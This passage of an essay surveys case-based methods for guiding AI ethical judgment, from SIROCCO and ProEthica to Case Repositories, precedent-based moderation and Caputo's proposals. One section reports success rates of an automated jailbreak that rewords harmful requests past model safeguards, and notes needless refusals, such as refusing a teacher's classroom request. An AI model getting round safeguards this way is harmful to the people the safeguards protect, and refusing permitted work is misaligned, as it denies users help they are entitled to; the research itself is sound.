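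*Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval* (Arulanandam and de Silva, 2026) uses a language model to divide court judgments in a similar way, into facts, issues, decision and reasoning. A quick search ranks whole documents by shared words and by embeddings, and merges the two rankings. A slower step then compares corresponding sections. SIROCCO also followed a quick search with a more careful one, but its second step checked that the matching actions were done by one person in the first case and by one person in the second.

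ProEthica could lose that check if it only compares lists of components, because Nadia's dilemma at the warehouse would then look much like the invented case of Omar and Lena, which contains the same types of fact. But ProEthica also extracts the order and causes of events, so it has some of the information needed to tell the cases apart.

### Building a repository of cases for a chatbot

The idea of steering language models with cases goes back at least to 2023, when Feng and colleagues proposed a process they called Case Repositories. They wanted to complement written principles with judgments about particular requests, and tried its first steps on requests for legal advice.

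They started with 33 "seed cases", many from an online legal forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should be, given that its games are free but include purchases and advertisements, and that it sells users' data.

Twenty legal experts then discussed how a chatbot should respond to such cases. They could choose among five types of response: a warning about content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites laws, and a follow-up question. For the game company, the experts said their choice would depend on where it operated, whether any users were minors, what data it collected, how its terms of service were worded, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

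OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote new cases by varying one of these dimensions at a time. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected data separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. Finally, members of the public would rate each type of response to each case for appropriateness and possible harm, and correct any details that made no sense.

This process resembles the third step of Strong's procedure, in which a person uses other cases to identify the morally relevant factors. It also explores hypothetical changes to a story, which the ethicists found missing from Truth-Teller. A language model can write a hundred variations of the game company's question for very little money.

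But the finished repository differs from the board's opinions. Experts name the dimensions, while the public makes the judgments, as ratings from 1 to 5. Nobody has to explain why a general answer suits one version of the case and a refusal suits another. A repository of such ratings is much like the preference data used to train a reward model, although people can still look up the individual cases.

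Feng and colleagues described how to build a repository but did not use one to steer a model. They pointed out that a repository kept outside the model would work with any model, and that a community could assemble its own.

### When precedents are binding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023; final version 2025), by two members of the same team, compared past decisions with written rules as guides to making decisions on two tasks. The first was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The second was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as two groups of people with different experience of such posts would.

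Their method has three steps:

1. A program uses embeddings to retrieve the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of them as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the decision in the new case.

Ninety-five people took part. Chen and Zhang also gave the task to language models, which judged one past case at a time. For comparison, other decisions relied on the community's guidelines or the instructions for rating toxicity. Accuracy meant agreement with the decisions the group had actually made:

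| Group | Gain over written rules, people | Gain over written rules, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts but not been a target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (could be chance) | 10.6 points (could be chance) |

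These large gains make sense because communities often have norms that they never write down, and a moderator's past decisions reveal them. Chen and Zhang suggest that AmItheAsshole was different because its moderators were lenient even in ambiguous cases.

The people using precedents also gave a final decision of their own, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups with significant gains, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. So people could read 15 relevant cases, mark the ones that applied, and still decide much as if they had read only the rules. (AmItheAsshole was again the exception. There the free decisions beat the rules by 20 points.)

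That result raises a doubt about SIROCCO and ProEthica, which show people relevant cases and leave them free to decide. If it also held for engineers, good retrieval alone might do little to bring their decisions into line with the board's. It may not hold for them, because the participants saw only outcomes, such as "remove", while an engineer can read the board's reasons. An engineer also has more at stake than someone judging a batch of ten comments, and has good reason to depart from a wrong precedent. The study's accuracy measure would count any such departure as an error.

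### Short rules with cases, or long rules?

More recent work includes cases in the model's training. OpenAI had trained some of its models to reason about detailed written safety rules before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether smaller open models would do better with short, general rules and a few illustrative cases.

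One example is a teacher who wants students to practise attacking a simple website that the class hosts itself. A model with the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would probably refuse. A past case could show the model that the target matters, and that code for a classroom exercise is less worrying if it would be hard to reuse against a real system.

The researchers first put the rules or the cases into the prompt, without any training. They then used an automated attack that rewords harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

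| Model | No safety instructions | Long rules | Short rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84% | 56% | 48% |

Short rules with cases beat long rules for all three models. But both LLaMA models resisted this attack best with no safety instructions. Only Deepthought, which was built to reason before answering, was safer with short rules and cases than with no instructions.

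Training helped LLaMA-3-8B but did little for Deepthought. After LLaMA-3-8B was trained on 500 examples of reasoning with short rules and cases, 30% of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with 38% after training on long rules and 44% with neither. The same training lowered Deepthought's rate only from 84% to 79%, whereas putting the short rules and cases in its prompt lowered it to 48%. Jin and colleagues then developed a reinforcement learning method, which they report makes models safer while reducing needless refusals.

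It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the cases, because one version had long rules and the other had short rules plus cases. No version had short rules alone, so the cases may have helped, or the long rules may have been too much for small models to follow. Today's much stronger models might follow long rules well.

The cases also illustrated safe and unsafe responses without any board having argued over them, so they were not expert cases in the sense used for SIROCCO. The legal analogy in the title is therefore loose, since a precedent gets its authority from a court that had to decide a real dispute and give its reasons.

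Other researchers use no cases at all. *PolicyAlign* (2026) observes that organisations often have a written policy but no collection of good and bad answers. It uses a model that can see the policy to teach a model that can't see it to answer in the same way. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) does use cases, and has a model derive a written guideline from contrasting ones. This is principle induction, as in MedEthEx, but the result is a guideline in ordinary language instead of a logical formula.

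### Caputo on cases and constitutions

Caputo argues that developers should combine cases and written principles, as courts do. He wrote most of his essay in 2024 and has since started working with the team behind Case Repositories.

His main example of using principles is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a list of written principles. An AI model judges which answers follow them best. People can read and debate such a list, which they can't do with thousands of separate preferences. But a principle such as "do what is good for humanity" leaves the model to work out what that means from what it learned in training, so nobody can predict how it will apply the phrase to an unfamiliar problem.

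Cases can make a principle more specific. If a model is given examples of how people applied "fairness" to a school, a workplace and a court, its developers can better predict how it will apply the word next. The board's opinions similarly made Section II.1.a more specific, since its wording didn't require engineers to warn tenants directly.

Caputo finds two main faults in the case-based methods of the time. First, a repository doesn't determine which similarities a model will rely on when it extends the cases to a new one, which is the problem of relevance that Sunstein and others had raised about legal analogy. Second, experts choose the dimensions along which the cases vary, so the repository leaves out distinctions that matter to people who had no part in that choice.

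He proposes starting with principles that members of the public have chosen. A language model would write difficult cases for each principle, and people would decide them and explain their decisions. Suppose one group starts from "protect privacy" and another from "protect children", and both conclude that the game company's chatbot should ask about the players' ages. The shared answer would become a fixed point for later cases, even though the groups disagree about why it is right.

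When principles conflict, Caputo wants higher-order principles to determine which takes priority. For example, a model might normally follow majority opinion, but not when a minority's basic rights are at stake. He also wants the public to be able to correct how a model extends its cases, much as a legislature can pass a law to overturn a court's interpretation.

Collecting reasons is a clear improvement on collecting ratings from 1 to 5, because the reason for a decision affects which later cases it covers. The example of the warehouse workers who had noticed the sagging roof showed this. Caputo's plan to remove the experts is less convincing. He suggests that relevant similarities should emerge as the language model generates many different cases. But the variations would then depend on the same training that he doesn't trust to interpret "good for humanity". The model might never vary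 an advertiser's data practices, which several lawyers immediately thought to do.

It might be better to keep the experts and let other people add to their list. Lawyers know which facts change a company's legal duties, but parents who play the games with their children may notice something the lawyers missed. Caputo says that only experiments can show which combination works.

### Can people still inspect the comparison?

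When SIROCCO ranks Case 90-5 above the case of Omar and Lena, a person can trace the result to the facts that were left unmatched. Embeddings give only a distance between two opinions, so a person can't tell from it whether the opinions are close because both concern a hidden danger or because both mention apartments.

ProEthica recovers some of the information hidden in an embedding. Users can trace its similarity scores to particular components, so they can see that two cases share a principle but differ in the engineer's actions. But it still matches components by the distance between their embeddings. Users can see that the program paired "verify AI-generated designs" with an obligation in an older case, but they have to judge for themselves whether the two duties are alike.

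Chen and Zhang's method lists the precedents that determined each decision. A moderator can use the list to see why two similar comments had different outcomes, and may find that one person thought a precedent applied and another did not. But to save effort, Chen and Zhang asked only whether a precedent applied, not why. The board's opinion in Case 90-5 would be far less useful if the board had only marked Case 84-5 "yes" and Case 82-2 "no".

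McConomy (2026) describes a more demanding record, in which a language model breaks a comparison into conditions, marks each one as present, partly present or absent, and quotes the evidence from the case. For Nadia, one condition might be that people are in danger without knowing it. A reader who disagrees with a label can check whether the quotation supports it.

Training a model on cases, as Jin and colleagues did, loses most of this. The trained model answers without retrieving any of the cases, so if it refuses a teacher's request, the teacher has no precedent to distinguish from their own case.

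### Is the stated reason the one that decided?

Truth-Teller built its sentence about Victor's stronger reason of fairness directly from the tags used in the comparison. A language model can write an equally clear sentence that has no connection to how it reached its answer. For example, it might write that Case 90-5 applies to Nadia because workers are in danger, even though it would have produced the same answer if the only problem were a leaking gutter.

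Binding precedents solve part of this problem. In Chen and Zhang's method, the chosen precedents determine the decision, because the program calculates the decision from them. But it is still unclear why the model chose those precedents.

A person can test a stated reason by changing the facts. If a model's stated reason is the danger to the workers, someone can change the story so that the roof is sound, keep everything else the same, and ask again. If the model still treats Case 90-5 as a precedent, the danger wasn't decisive. Someone can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the owner's nationality, and see whether the answer changes. These tests take little effort now that a language model can write the variations, but they only detect influences that someone thinks to test.

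Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of the moral abilities of language models from 2020 to mid-2025. All but one tested the model's verdicts, and 33 also asked for justifications. Only 23 tested whether a model could weigh the morally relevant features of a situation, and only three tested whether it could recognise that it needed more information. Almost all used stories whose writers had already picked out the morally relevant features.

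That leaves a gap in the work language models are supposed to take over from human encoders. If Nadia mentioned the loading bay only in passing, a good human adviser would stop and ask whether anyone works under the roof. Snoswell and colleagues counted only one study that had given models raw information and left them to find the morally relevant details.

The theory of precedent offers a check that doesn't depend on the model's explanation. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to the way machine-learning systems draw on their training data, and they have written software that computes with it. If a model accepted the decision in Case 90-5 but approved of Nadia's silence, a program like this could detect the inconsistency. The researchers found that the theory suits some datasets better than others. Someone still has to list the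 factors in each case and decide which side each one favours. If a language model does this, people need to check its list against the original story.
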